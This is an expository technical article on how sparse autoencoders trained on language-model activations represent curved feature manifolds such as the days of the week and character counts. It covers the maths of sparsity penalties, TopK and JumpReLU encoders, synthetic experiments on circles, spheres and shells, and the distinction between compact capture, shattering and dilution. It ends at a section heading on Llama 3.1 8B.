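# How sparse autoencoders fragment feature manifolds into many latents

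## What are sparse autoencoder latents, and what is a feature manifold?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called a dictionary. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts. It appeals to researchers because many dictionary entries respond to something a person can name, such as a language or a place.

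Quantities such as years and temperatures fit this scheme less well. Their values vary gradually, and networks often represent them along a curve. The dictionary then tends to have many entries for that one curve, each responding to a short stretch of it.

### Directions and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. If the list has $d$ numbers, the vector is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and activation space is the space of all such points. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the vector that runs from layer to layer is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the output of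 every layer so far. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore have little reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 512th, to mean anything, and they look for meaningful directions instead.

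The usual assumption about those directions is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put in terms of features. A feature is something the network itself represents, for instance that the text is in Arabic. On this hypothesis each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$, and an activation with several features present is their weighted sum,

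$$x = a_1 W_1 + a_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The best-known evidence is older than large language models: in word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but when $d$ is large it has room for far more that are *almost* perpendicular. A network can use these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, the features interfere: when one is present, others appear to be faintly present too. Interference does little harm if each feature is absent on most inputs, since such features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this with five features and two dimensions. When all five features were usually present,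 the network represented only the two most important. When the features became sparse, it represented more of them, using directions that were not all perpendicular.

### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition makes the feature directions hard to find because there are more unknown directions than coordinates to solve for them. Sparsity makes the problem tractable. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) treated the task as sparse dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field had developed in the 1990s to study vision, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Within weeks, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons.

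The machinery is simple. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ of $N$ numbers, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

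Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how well $x$ matches one pattern. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how strong a match must be to produce a nonzero entry in $z$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space. A latent consists of one encoder row and its corresponding decoder column. It fires when its entry in $z$ is above zero, adding its direction, scaled by that entry, to the reconstruction. The number of latents $N$ is the dictionary width, usually many times $d$.

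Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Neither term depends on meaning or on what the larger network later does with $x$. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage because they could then use the downstream effects as an independent check on the latents.

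Ideally, training would keep L0, the number of latents active on an input, small. But L0 is a count and has no useful gradient, so the L1 penalty serves as a substitute. It has the known side effect of shrinking every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Later variants mostly differ in how they avoid these problems. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which zeroes any activation below a learned threshold and passes the rest unchanged, and they trained on L0 itself using an estimated gradient. The TopK version of Gao and colleagues has no penalty term. It keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and discards the rest, so L0 equals $k$. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, an average of $k$ per input, so a complicated input can use more than $k$ latents and a simple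 one fewer. A Matryoshka autoencoder nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation by itself, which tends to put general patterns in the innermost dictionary.

Transcoders and crosscoders use the same kind of latent as sparse autoencoders, but for different tasks. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so its latents describe a step of computation. A crosscoder uses one shared set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers.

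Many papers call the latents "features", which assumes that each latent matches something the network represents. That may well be true of a latent for Arabic text. It is much less clear for a quantity that varies continuously, so "latent" and "feature" need separate meanings in that case.

### Feature manifolds

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguished two claims within the phrase "features are directions." The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, an amount along a single line. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that when two are present their vectors add, and a stronger instance of a feature is the same vector scaled up. Olah considered the second claim much more fundamental and thought most interpretability work could remain valid without the first.

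What prompted his note was a finding by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, that some language models place the days of the week in order around a circle. In idealised form, with $t$ running from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the day contributes

$$\phi(t) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi t}{7}\right) u_1 + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi t}{7}\right) u_2$$

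where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are two perpendicular directions. Sunday then sits beside Monday, which no arrangement along a straight line could manage without pulling other neighbours apart.

The other standard example is a character count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, counts the characters since the last line break so that it can wrap text at a fixed width. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens with that count. The 150 averages form a long, twisting curve that looks like a helix from one angle and, unlike the curve for the days, has two ends.

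*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives a definition that covers both. A concept can take a set of values $\mathcal{Z}$, and a map $\phi$ assigns each value a point in activation space. If the map is continuous and never sends two values to the same point, the set of these points, $\mathcal{M} = \phi(\mathcal{Z})$, is a representation manifold, or feature manifold. Under mild conditions, it has the same overall shape as $\mathcal{Z}$. An interval of values gives a curve, a circle gives a loop and a rectangle gives a sheet, though any of these may be bent.

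The seven days of the week give only seven points. They form a circle only if the network also uses the positions between them, for example by placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, as in Olah's illustration. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope. They observe curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, but whether those structures meet the mathematical definition of a manifold is still open.

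A manifold has an intrinsic dimension and an ambient dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. This is one for the circle of days, because an angle is enough, and also one for the character count. The ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold. An ideal circle lies in a plane, so its ambient dimension is two. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues found that six perpendicular directions account for 95 per cent of the variance among their 150 averages, so its ambient dimension is roughly six if we ignore the remaining variance.

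Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, trace the bending of a one-dimensional quantity through six dimensions to how later layers read the activation. A layer's basic operation is a linear projection, a weighted sum of coordinates. If a quantity $z$ lies along a straight line, such a projection can recover only $z$ and rescaled or shifted copies of it. To make $z^2$ available as well, some coordinate has to vary as $z^2$, which turns the line into a parabola. In their construction, making every polynomial up to degree $p$ available takes $p+2$ dimensions, one of which only keeps the vector's length fixed. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular dimension would be wasteful, and a single dimension would not separate them well enough, so a rippling curve in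 a handful of dimensions is a middle ground.

The same argument suggests that the circles look tidy partly because they are plotted in two dimensions. When Modell and colleagues plotted the representations of days and months in Mistral 7B, a small open model, in three dimensions, the loops also moved up and down along the third. An idealised circle of days therefore has an ambient dimension of two, but the loop in the model probably has a higher one.

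A point on a manifold also has a distance from the origin, which represents how strongly the feature is present. Modell and colleagues write a feature's contribution to an activation as $\rho\, v$, where the direction $v$ is a vector of length one that gives the feature's value, such as Tuesday, and the distance $\rho$ is a non-negative number that gives its strength. Weak and strong activations of Tuesday therefore point the same way, and as $\rho$ falls to zero the whole circle shrinks to a point. Olah describes each point of the manifold as sweeping out a ray. Each ray alone looks like a conventional one-dimensional feature, so a manifold resembles an infinite, continuous family of such features, none privileged over its neighbours.

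### Activations as sums of manifolds

A single activation rarely holds one thing. The token "Tuesday" may come near the end of a line, in a Spanish sentence about football, and the vector has to carry all of that together. Bhalla and colleagues model the situation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

There are many manifolds $\mathcal{M}_i$, and $S$ is the small set of them active on this input. Each active manifold contributes a single point. The simplest manifold is a ray, whose points are all multiples of one fixed direction, and if every $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition still arises when the ambient dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than $d$, so their subspaces cannot all be perpendicular. Engels and colleagues had proposed much the same picture in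 2024, with low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

Bhalla and colleagues treat the formula as a hypothesis about real networks, as do Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) in *Structuring Sparsity*. The formula is useful because it splits the decoding of an activation into two questions: which manifolds are active, and where on each of them the activation lies. Fel and colleagues argue that the two call for different treatment. Few manifolds are active at once, so a preference for sparse answers makes sense for the first question. It has no obvious place in the second, where every position on the circle is as good as any other. A standard sparse autoencoder uses one set of latents, under a single sparsity constraint, for both questions.

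A circle lies in a plane, and since a latent's activation cannot be negative, four latents are enough to reproduce it exactly, one pointing each way along each of the plane's two axes. At most two of them fire on any point. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders of various widths, with an L1 penalty, only on points from a circle. As they added latents beyond four, each latent fired on a smaller share of the points, and the loss kept falling slowly until the circle took up dozens of latents. Four latents can already reproduce every point, so the others must be lowering the loss in some other way.

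## Why does a sparsity penalty reward covering a curve with many narrow latents?

Four latents already reproduce every point on a circle, so a fifth can't improve the reconstruction. But it can lower the L1 penalty, because the sum of the activations is smaller when the active latents point more closely towards the activation vector. For a point at distance one from the centre, halfway between two perpendicular latents, each latent needs an activation of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A single latent pointing at the point would give the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.

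Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, applies this reasoning to dictionaries of any size. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same point and the dictionary has a spare latent, aligning the spare with that point lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy. In a wide enough dictionary, this can continue until every ray of data has its own latent. Points on the same ray can share a latent because they differ only in how strongly it fires. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, only four latents fired, one for each arm. Every point on a circle lies on its own ray, so no finite number of latents can cover all the rays this way.

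The possible saving is limited, however. Suppose a point $x$ of length one is an exact sum of latents, $x = \sum_j z_j d_j$, where the $d_j$ are decoder directions of length one and the activations $z_j$ are not negative. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$1 = \|x\| \le \sum_j z_j$$

The L1 penalty for an exact reconstruction is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only if every active latent points at $x$. The argument relies on decoder directions having a fixed length. Otherwise training could double the length of every direction, halve every activation and cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some autoencoders fix the lengths at one, and others multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction in the penalty. Dorrell shows that the two versions have the same optimal solutions up to scaling. Michaud and colleagues used the second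 in their experiments.

### The cost on a circle

The saving is easy to calculate for an ideal sparse coder, a procedure that finds the cheapest set of activations for each point without having to compute it in a single step. Place $n$ decoder directions evenly around a unit circle, so that neighbours are $\delta = 2\pi/n$ apart. For a point at angle $\theta$ past one direction, the cheapest exact reconstruction uses that direction and the next, with activations

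$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(\delta - \theta)}{\sin\delta}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\delta}$$

Their sum simplifies to

$$z_1 + z_2 = \frac{\cos(\theta - \delta/2)}{\cos(\delta/2)}$$

This is 1 when the point coincides with a direction and rises to $1/\cos(\pi/n)$ halfway to the next one. Averaged over the circle, the L1 cost is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

Now suppose that only one latent may fire on each point. Exact reconstruction is no longer possible, and the best available choice is the nearest direction, scaled to match the point as closely as it can. If the nearest direction is an angle $\theta$ away, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$, with an average over the circle of

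$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

| Latents on the circle | Mean L1 cost, two nearest latents, exact | Mean squared error, one latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

As the number of latents $n$ grows, the unweighted L1 penalty approaches 1 and the error approaches 0. For large $n$, both gaps are close to $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so doubling the number of latents cuts each gap to about a quarter. Most of the gain therefore comes from the early latents. With a penalty weight of 0.1, going from four latents to eight lowers the weighted penalty by about 0.02 per point, while all the latents after the 24th together lower it by less than 0.001.

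In the exact solution, almost every point activates two latents, whatever the value of $n$. As $n$ grows, each latent's receptive field, the range of points on which it fires, shrinks. The field extends from one neighbouring latent to the other, covering half the circle when $n$ is 4, a quarter when $n$ is 8 and 30 degrees when $n$ is 24. So the penalty does not directly reward narrow latents. They become narrow because reconstructing a point incurs a smaller penalty when the latents used are close to it in direction, and with more latents available each point has a closer one.

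A finite penalty weight also shrinks the activations slightly, so the reconstruction is no longer quite exact. Dorrell gives a test for whether another latent can still help in that case. With the loss written as squared error plus $\lambda$ times the L1 norm, an additional latent lowers the loss as long as the reconstruction error at some point has a length above $\lambda/2$. On the circle, the longest error with $n$ evenly spaced latents works out at

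$$\frac{\lambda}{2\cos(\pi/n)}$$

which exceeds $\lambda/2$ for every finite $n$. An ideal coder can therefore always lower its loss by adding a latent, but at $n = 24$ the longest error is less than one per cent above the limit. A real dictionary, with other things to represent, would have little reason to go much further on the circle alone.

### What a one-layer encoder can compute

A standard sparse autoencoder computes its code with a one-layer ReLU encoder, which doesn't search for the code with the lowest penalty. With four latents, the encoder can still produce that code exactly, because the ideal activations are the positive and negative parts of the two coordinates, which a ReLU with zero bias computes.

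With more than four latents, the encoder can only approximate the ideal code. In that code, a latent's activation peaks sharply at its own direction, because the neighbour that fires with it changes there. A ReLU latent's activation on a unit circle is a cosine shifted by the bias and cut off at zero, so its peak is round. Suppose eight such latents each fire over the same quarter of the circle as in the ideal code. If the reconstruction has the right length at each latent's own direction, it is 37 per cent too long halfway between neighbouring directions.

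Wider receptive fields even out the error. If each of the eight latents fires over 135 degrees, so that three overlap at almost every point, the length of the reconstruction varies by less than 8 per cent around the circle. With the average length set to 1, the mean L1 penalty is about 1.15, compared with the ideal 1.055 and 1.273 for four latents. The simpler encoder therefore still achieves more than half of the ideal reduction.

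The trained autoencoders behave as this calculation suggests. In Michaud and colleagues' circle experiment, the decoder directions get closer together around the circle as the dictionary grows from 4 latents to 8 and then 24.

Rounded, overlapping responses also appear in older work on biologically plausible networks. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) describes a related objective whose best solutions tile a manifold with localised receptive fields. For a circle, each field becomes a truncated cosine as the number of units goes to infinity. Tiling is therefore a more general result of representing a continuous shape with non-negative units, and isn't specific to language models or to how sparse autoencoders are trained.

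### Why spheres absorb more latents than circles

The circle leaves little to gain, since its four-latent solution is already within 27 per cent of the lowest possible cost. More dimensions leave more. In $d$ dimensions, the counterpart of the four latents is a plus-and-minus basis, with one latent pointing each way along every axis, or $2d$ in total. It reproduces any point exactly, with an L1 cost equal to the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. For points spread uniformly over a unit sphere, the mean is

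$$d \,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\big((d+1)/2\big)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula gives 1.273 in two dimensions and about 2.33 in eight. The minimum is still 1, because a latent aimed directly at a point costs the same in any number of dimensions. The possible saving in eight dimensions is therefore about five times as large as on the circle.

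Reducing the excess penalty takes far more latents on a high-dimensional sphere than on a circle. The excess depends on the square of the angle between a point and the latents around it, and reducing that angle everywhere on a sphere in $d$ dimensions requires covering a surface of $d-1$ dimensions. With $n$ well-spread latents, the excess falls roughly as $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, so halving it takes about 1.4 times as many latents on the circle and about eleven times as many on a sphere in eight dimensions. If the penalty levels off after a few dozen latents on the circle, it should keep falling for thousands on such a sphere.

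Michaud and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on one synthetic shape at a time. Their spheres were hollow, with every point at distance one from the centre. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 weight of 0.1 for 12,000 steps, with 2,048 points per step, and recorded the final loss $L(n)$ for different numbers of latents. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling as the number of latents increased to at least 10,000.

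A power law, $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$, was fitted to the curves between 100 and 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the slope $\beta$ was about 0.05, so a hundredfold increase in the number of latents lowers the loss by about a fifth. The power law can't continue indefinitely, because the penalty keeps the total loss above a fixed minimum, but it shows that further tiling can keep lowering the loss even when each step gains little. When a dictionary has many features to cover, latents that tile one manifold are unavailable for rarer features.

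### What happens when the strength varies

A hollow sphere is an unusual shape for a feature because it includes every direction at only one strength. When the strength varies, the data also fill the rays between the manifold and the origin, which Olah described for Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues likewise treat magnitude as an extra dimension of every feature.

Michaud and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with thick shells, whose points lay at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre. This time the loss stopped falling once the number of latents reached about twice the ambient dimension, which is about 16 latents for a shell in eight dimensions. They take this as a sign that the autoencoder had learned the plus-and-minus basis. JumpReLU autoencoders, trained with a different sparsity penalty, levelled off at about the same point. They consider the shells more realistic than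 the hollow spheres, and they call the plateau probably the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds use up large numbers of latents.

The objective alone doesn't explain the plateau. For an ideal coder, doubling the length of a point only doubles its activations. The same latents still give the lowest L1 penalty, and covering the shell with more latents lowers that penalty by the same proportion as before. Dorrell argues more generally that points on one ray share a latent whatever their distance from the origin. The ideal solution would therefore tile a shell as finely as a hollow sphere, but the trained autoencoders did not.

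Michaud and colleagues do not say why. A likely reason lies in the encoder. A ReLU latent with zero bias fires on exactly half of all directions, at any radius. To fire on a narrower range it needs a negative bias, which means that the match between the point and the latent's encoder direction has to exceed some positive level $\tau$. For a point at radius $r$ and at an angle $\theta$ from the encoder direction, and with the encoder row scaled to length one, the latent fires when

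$$r\cos\theta > \tau$$

On a hollow sphere, $r$ is always 1, so $\tau$ alone sets the width of a latent's receptive field. On a shell, the width also depends on the radius, and a latent that fires at the inner edge can't be narrow at the outer edge. To fire at the inner edge, where $r = 0.5$, a latent must have $\tau$ below 0.5. At the outer edge, where $r = 2$, it then fires on every point within at least 75.5 degrees of its direction, a range of at least 151 degrees.

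The bias causes a second problem for a ReLU latent, because it subtracts a constant from the activation. A latent tuned to give the right length at radius 1 gives too little at smaller radii and too much at larger ones. Only a zero bias makes the activation proportional to the radius, but a latent with zero bias again covers half of all directions. The plus-and-minus basis has neither problem, since all its biases are zero and it reconstructs points exactly at every distance from the centre.

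A JumpReLU latent avoids the second problem because it passes activations above its threshold unchanged, but it still has the first. Suppose eight evenly spaced JumpReLU latents cover a flat ring of points with the same range of radii, and their thresholds are set so that only the nearest latent fires at radius 0.5. At radius 2, three or four latents fire on each point, and because each passes on its full activation, the reconstruction is twice as long as it should be.

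An autoencoder could repair the outer radii with additional latents that point back towards the centre, so this reasoning makes tiling less favourable but does not rule it out. It also suggests that the amount of radial variation matters. The shells cover a fourfold range. If a feature's strength varied by only 10 per cent, a latent that fired at the lowest strength could be as narrow as 25 degrees on either side at the highest, which leaves room for some tiling. Michaud and colleagues tested no variation and a great deal of it. How well the plateau carries over to real features would depend on where they lie between these extremes.

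Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how the loss curves would change if a feature's curve rippled through many dimensions, as the one for the character count does. An ideal coder might gain more by covering such a curve with narrow latents than by covering a flat circle. The plus-and-minus basis would need a pair of latents for each ambient dimension, and many of them would often be active. But the number of latents needed to follow the curve closely would still grow slowly, because the curve has only one intrinsic dimension.

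### Limiting the number of latents instead

Many recent autoencoders limit how many latents fire without constraining the sum of their activations. The mathematical analysis in *AbsTopK* (2025) links the ReLU encoder to the L1 penalty, and the JumpReLU and TopK encoders to L0, the number of active latents.

A penalty on the number of active latents can also favour tiling if one nearby latent can replace two distant ones with little loss of accuracy. This differs from the L1 penalty, which favours latents that line up better with the data. Suppose each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss. On a unit circle, the four-latent solution has two latents active at almost every point, so its loss is about 0.2. Eight latents used one at a time give a loss of 0.15, with 0.1 from the active latent and 0.05 from the squared error.

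Under TopK, whether tiling reduces the error depends on the fixed limit $k$. With $k = 1$ on the circle, adding latents lowers the error from 0.182 to 0.050 to 0.006. With $k = 2$, four latents already bring the error to zero, so adding more can't improve it. With $k = 4$, eight latents that each fire on half the circle, with four active at a time, also reproduce every point exactly. The TopK loss is zero for both this redundant solution and the four-latent one, so it doesn't penalize the extra latents, even though none of them is narrow.

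The same comparison applies in higher dimensions. A plus-and-minus basis in eight dimensions has eight latents active on nearly every point of a sphere, so a TopK autoencoder with a smaller $k$ cannot use it without reconstruction error. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out that TopK allows the same number of active latents on every input, whatever the dimension of the concepts, while ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents on some inputs than on others. When several manifolds are active at once, they must share the $k$ active latents, and $k = 64$ could leave only one or two for each.

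TopK also determines receptive fields differently, which may let it avoid the difficulty with shells. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, call ReLU an absolute activation, because whether a latent fires doesn't depend on the others, and TopK a relative one, because a latent has to be among the $k$ highest to fire. A ReLU latent therefore fires on one side of a flat boundary. Hindupur and colleagues describe the regions where TopK latents fire as unions of pyramids that extend outwards from a point, so angle separates one latent from another.

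If a TopK autoencoder has no biases, doubling an input vector doubles every latent's score without changing their ranking. TopK selects the same latents, so their activations and the reconstruction also double. An autoencoder that tiles a circle at one radius therefore tiles it at every radius with the same relative error. Its latents can be narrow without negative biases because each is active only where its score is among the k highest.

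Encoder biases weaken this property. As *SplInterp* (2025) sets out, latent $i$ ranks above latent $j$ when

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i > w_j \cdot x + b_j$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the encoder rows and $b_i$ and $b_j$ the biases. Equal biases cancel out. Unequal ones add a fixed advantage that matters a great deal near the centre and hardly at all far from it, so the ranking changes with the radius. Some TopK models do have a separate learned bias for each latent, including the one in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), so whether a particular dictionary escapes the problem depends on its design and on how far its biases differ.

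The difference between flat and angular boundaries also appears in a language model. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space around the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and coloured each point by the latent that responded most strongly. TopK latents divided the space by angle, while latents trained with an L1 penalty divided it with flat boundaries. This supports the geometry but doesn't show much about whether TopK dictionaries use angular boundaries to tile shapes of varying radius. The closest test is their synthetic experiment with bias-free TopK autoencoders, whose data mixed flat disks with other manifolds. In those mixtures, the way an autoencoder represented a shape changed with $k$. A cleaner test would train TopK autoencoders on a single shell, the case in which ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders stopped at twice the ambient dimension. With $k$ below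 the ambient dimension, the loss should keep falling as latents are added.

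## Do trained sparse autoencoders capture a manifold whole or break it up?

Trained sparse autoencoders mostly break a manifold up. In the autoencoders that researchers have tested, a curve takes up more latents than its dimensions require, and most of those latents cover only part of it. The parts also overlap, so the result is messier than a ring of evenly spaced latents. The main evidence comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who looked first at synthetic manifolds, where the right answer is known, and then at Llama 3.1 8B.

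### Three ways to represent a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, one small, fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and reproduces every point on it, with only the strength of each latent's activation changing from point to point. The four-latent solution for a circle fits this description but not their formal definition, which allows only as many latents as the manifold has ambient dimensions, or two for a circle.

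In shattering, different regions of the manifold use almost entirely different latents, each firing on its own patch. A larger manifold takes more latents to cover, whatever its ambient dimension.

Dilution lies in between. Several latents fire at each point on the manifold, and the active set changes gradually along it, with heavy overlap between neighbouring points. Because several latents cover each region, the group is much larger than the ambient dimension, and no small subset of it captures the whole manifold.

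The three also differ in which latents fire together. Under compact capture, a group's latents tend to fire together. Under shattering, they exclude one another, and under dilution, some pairs fire together while others exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the real problem for interpretability, because the group's joint activity preserves the manifold's shape but there is no simple rule for recovering it.

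### When theory guarantees capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture follows from three conditions. Suppose a manifold has ambient dimension $q$, and let the decoder directions $d_j$ have length one. The mutual coherence of the dictionary measures how close its two most similar directions are, counting opposite directions as similar:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

The conditions are that some group $S$ of exactly $q$ latents spans the manifold's subspace, that $\mu < 1/(2q-1)$, and that the full dictionary reconstructs every point $x$ on the manifold with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Then the group alone does nearly as well:

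$$\Big\| x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j \Big\| \le C\varepsilon$$

Here we measure $x$ from a fixed offset, which the autoencoder's bias can supply, and $C$ depends only on $q$ and $\mu$. The proof works because nearly perpendicular latents can't replace one another. If latents outside $S$ carried much of the activation, the reconstruction would move away from the subspace and the error would exceed $\varepsilon$. As $\mu$ approaches its limit, $C$ grows without bound.

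The theorem assumes that the group $S$ exists and doesn't show that training would find such a group. It also computes the activations with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the latent that best matches whatever is still unexplained and refits the activations of all the latents picked so far. A trained encoder has to compute the activations in a single pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity must fall short of the best sparse codes, a shortfall known as the amortisation gap.

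The sign of the activations is a further difficulty, because matching pursuit can add or subtract a latent's direction, whereas a ReLU autoencoder can only add it. As Fel and colleagues note, non-negative activations restrict a group of latents to a cone inside its subspace. Two perpendicular latents therefore cover only a quarter of a circle. Three latents 120 degrees apart would surround its centre, but their coherence would be 0.5, and the theorem's limit for a circle is 1/3. The plus-and-minus basis has a coherence of 1, because it contains opposite directions. The same conflict arises in any number of dimensions, since $q+1$ directions in a $q$-dimensional space always include a pair with a coherence of at least $1/q$. An ordinary autoencoder therefore can't satisfy all three conditions at a small error for a manifold that surrounds the origin. It may still capture the manifold compactly,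 but this theorem doesn't guarantee that.

A complementary result shows when capture is impossible. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, count the latents needed when at most $k$ may fire for one feature at distance $t$ from the origin. For $k$ below $q$, the number $n$ satisfies

$$n \ge C' \left( \frac{t}{\varepsilon} \right)^{(q-k)/k}$$

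where $C'$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With $q = 3$ and $k = 1$, halving the permitted error quadruples this minimum. Once $k$ reaches $q$, a basis of $q$ latents is enough, again with negative activations allowed. The result applies to features that fill a whole patch of directions in their subspace, as a sphere does. A thin curve through six dimensions, such as the one for the character count, fills no such patch, so the bound doesn't cover it.

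### A test on known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested the framework on synthetic data. They made 48 manifolds from six variants each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). They placed each manifold at random in a 128-dimensional space and rescaled it so that all had the same typical size. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained nine TopK autoencoders on two million of these points, each with 512 latents and a different value of $k$ from 3 to 25.

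The dictionaries had more than enough latents to capture every manifold compactly. The ambient dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to 126, so a plus-and-minus basis for every manifold would take 252 latents, about half of those available. A typical data point would need 10 or 11 of them at once, and a sum of four tori would need 16, the most of any data point. The larger values of $k$ were therefore high enough to capture all the manifolds in this way.

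Their score for compact capture is called restricted $R^2$. For one manifold and one autoencoder, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Run the autoencoder on the mixed data and keep the points in which the manifold is active.
2. Take the manifold's true contribution $m$ to each of those points, which is known because the data are synthetic.
3. Find the decoder direction that explains the most variance in these contributions, remove what it explains, and repeat until $s$ latents are selected.
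4. Set all other activations to zero, and decode the remaining ones into an estimate $\hat{m}_s$.
5. Compare the estimate with the truth:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat{m}_s\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar{m}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average contribution. A score near 1 when $s$ equals the ambient dimension means that a minimal group reproduces the manifold using the activations the encoder really assigns.

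The score peaked near $k = 4$, which is also the number of manifolds in each data point. Larger budgets gave dilution, which TopK permits because it doesn't penalize redundant latents. The only smaller budget tested, $k = 3$, gave shattering, so the evidence below the peak is thin. The position of the peak also depends on the measure. When Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fired together, the groups were cleanest with $k$ between about 8 and 16, a range that includes the 10 or 11 latents that a plus-and-minus basis would typically use.

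Restricted $R^2$ also has a weakness that comes from the sign of the activations. Suppose an autoencoder represents a circle perfectly with four latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis. The selection step picks one latent along each axis, after which the two opposite directions explain no further variance. With only the selected latents active, the estimate is correct where a coordinate is positive and zero where it is negative, so a perfect representation scores 0.5. A middling score is therefore weak evidence of fragmentation.

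A follow-up by Fel and colleagues largely removes this doubt. They raised the number of manifolds to 128, half of them straight segments, and used a TopK autoencoder whose activations could be negative, so a perfect basis would have scored 1. At its best setting, the autoencoder reached about 0.53. The data allowed much higher scores, since a calculation given the true subspaces reached 0.99 and dictionaries built from small groups of directions reached 0.93 to 0.97. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently repeated the experiment with a similar collection of shapes. Before any grouping, the latents of their ordinary autoencoder recovered an average of 0.36, and the figure stayed the same when some features tended to occur together.

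### A test on Llama 3.1 8B

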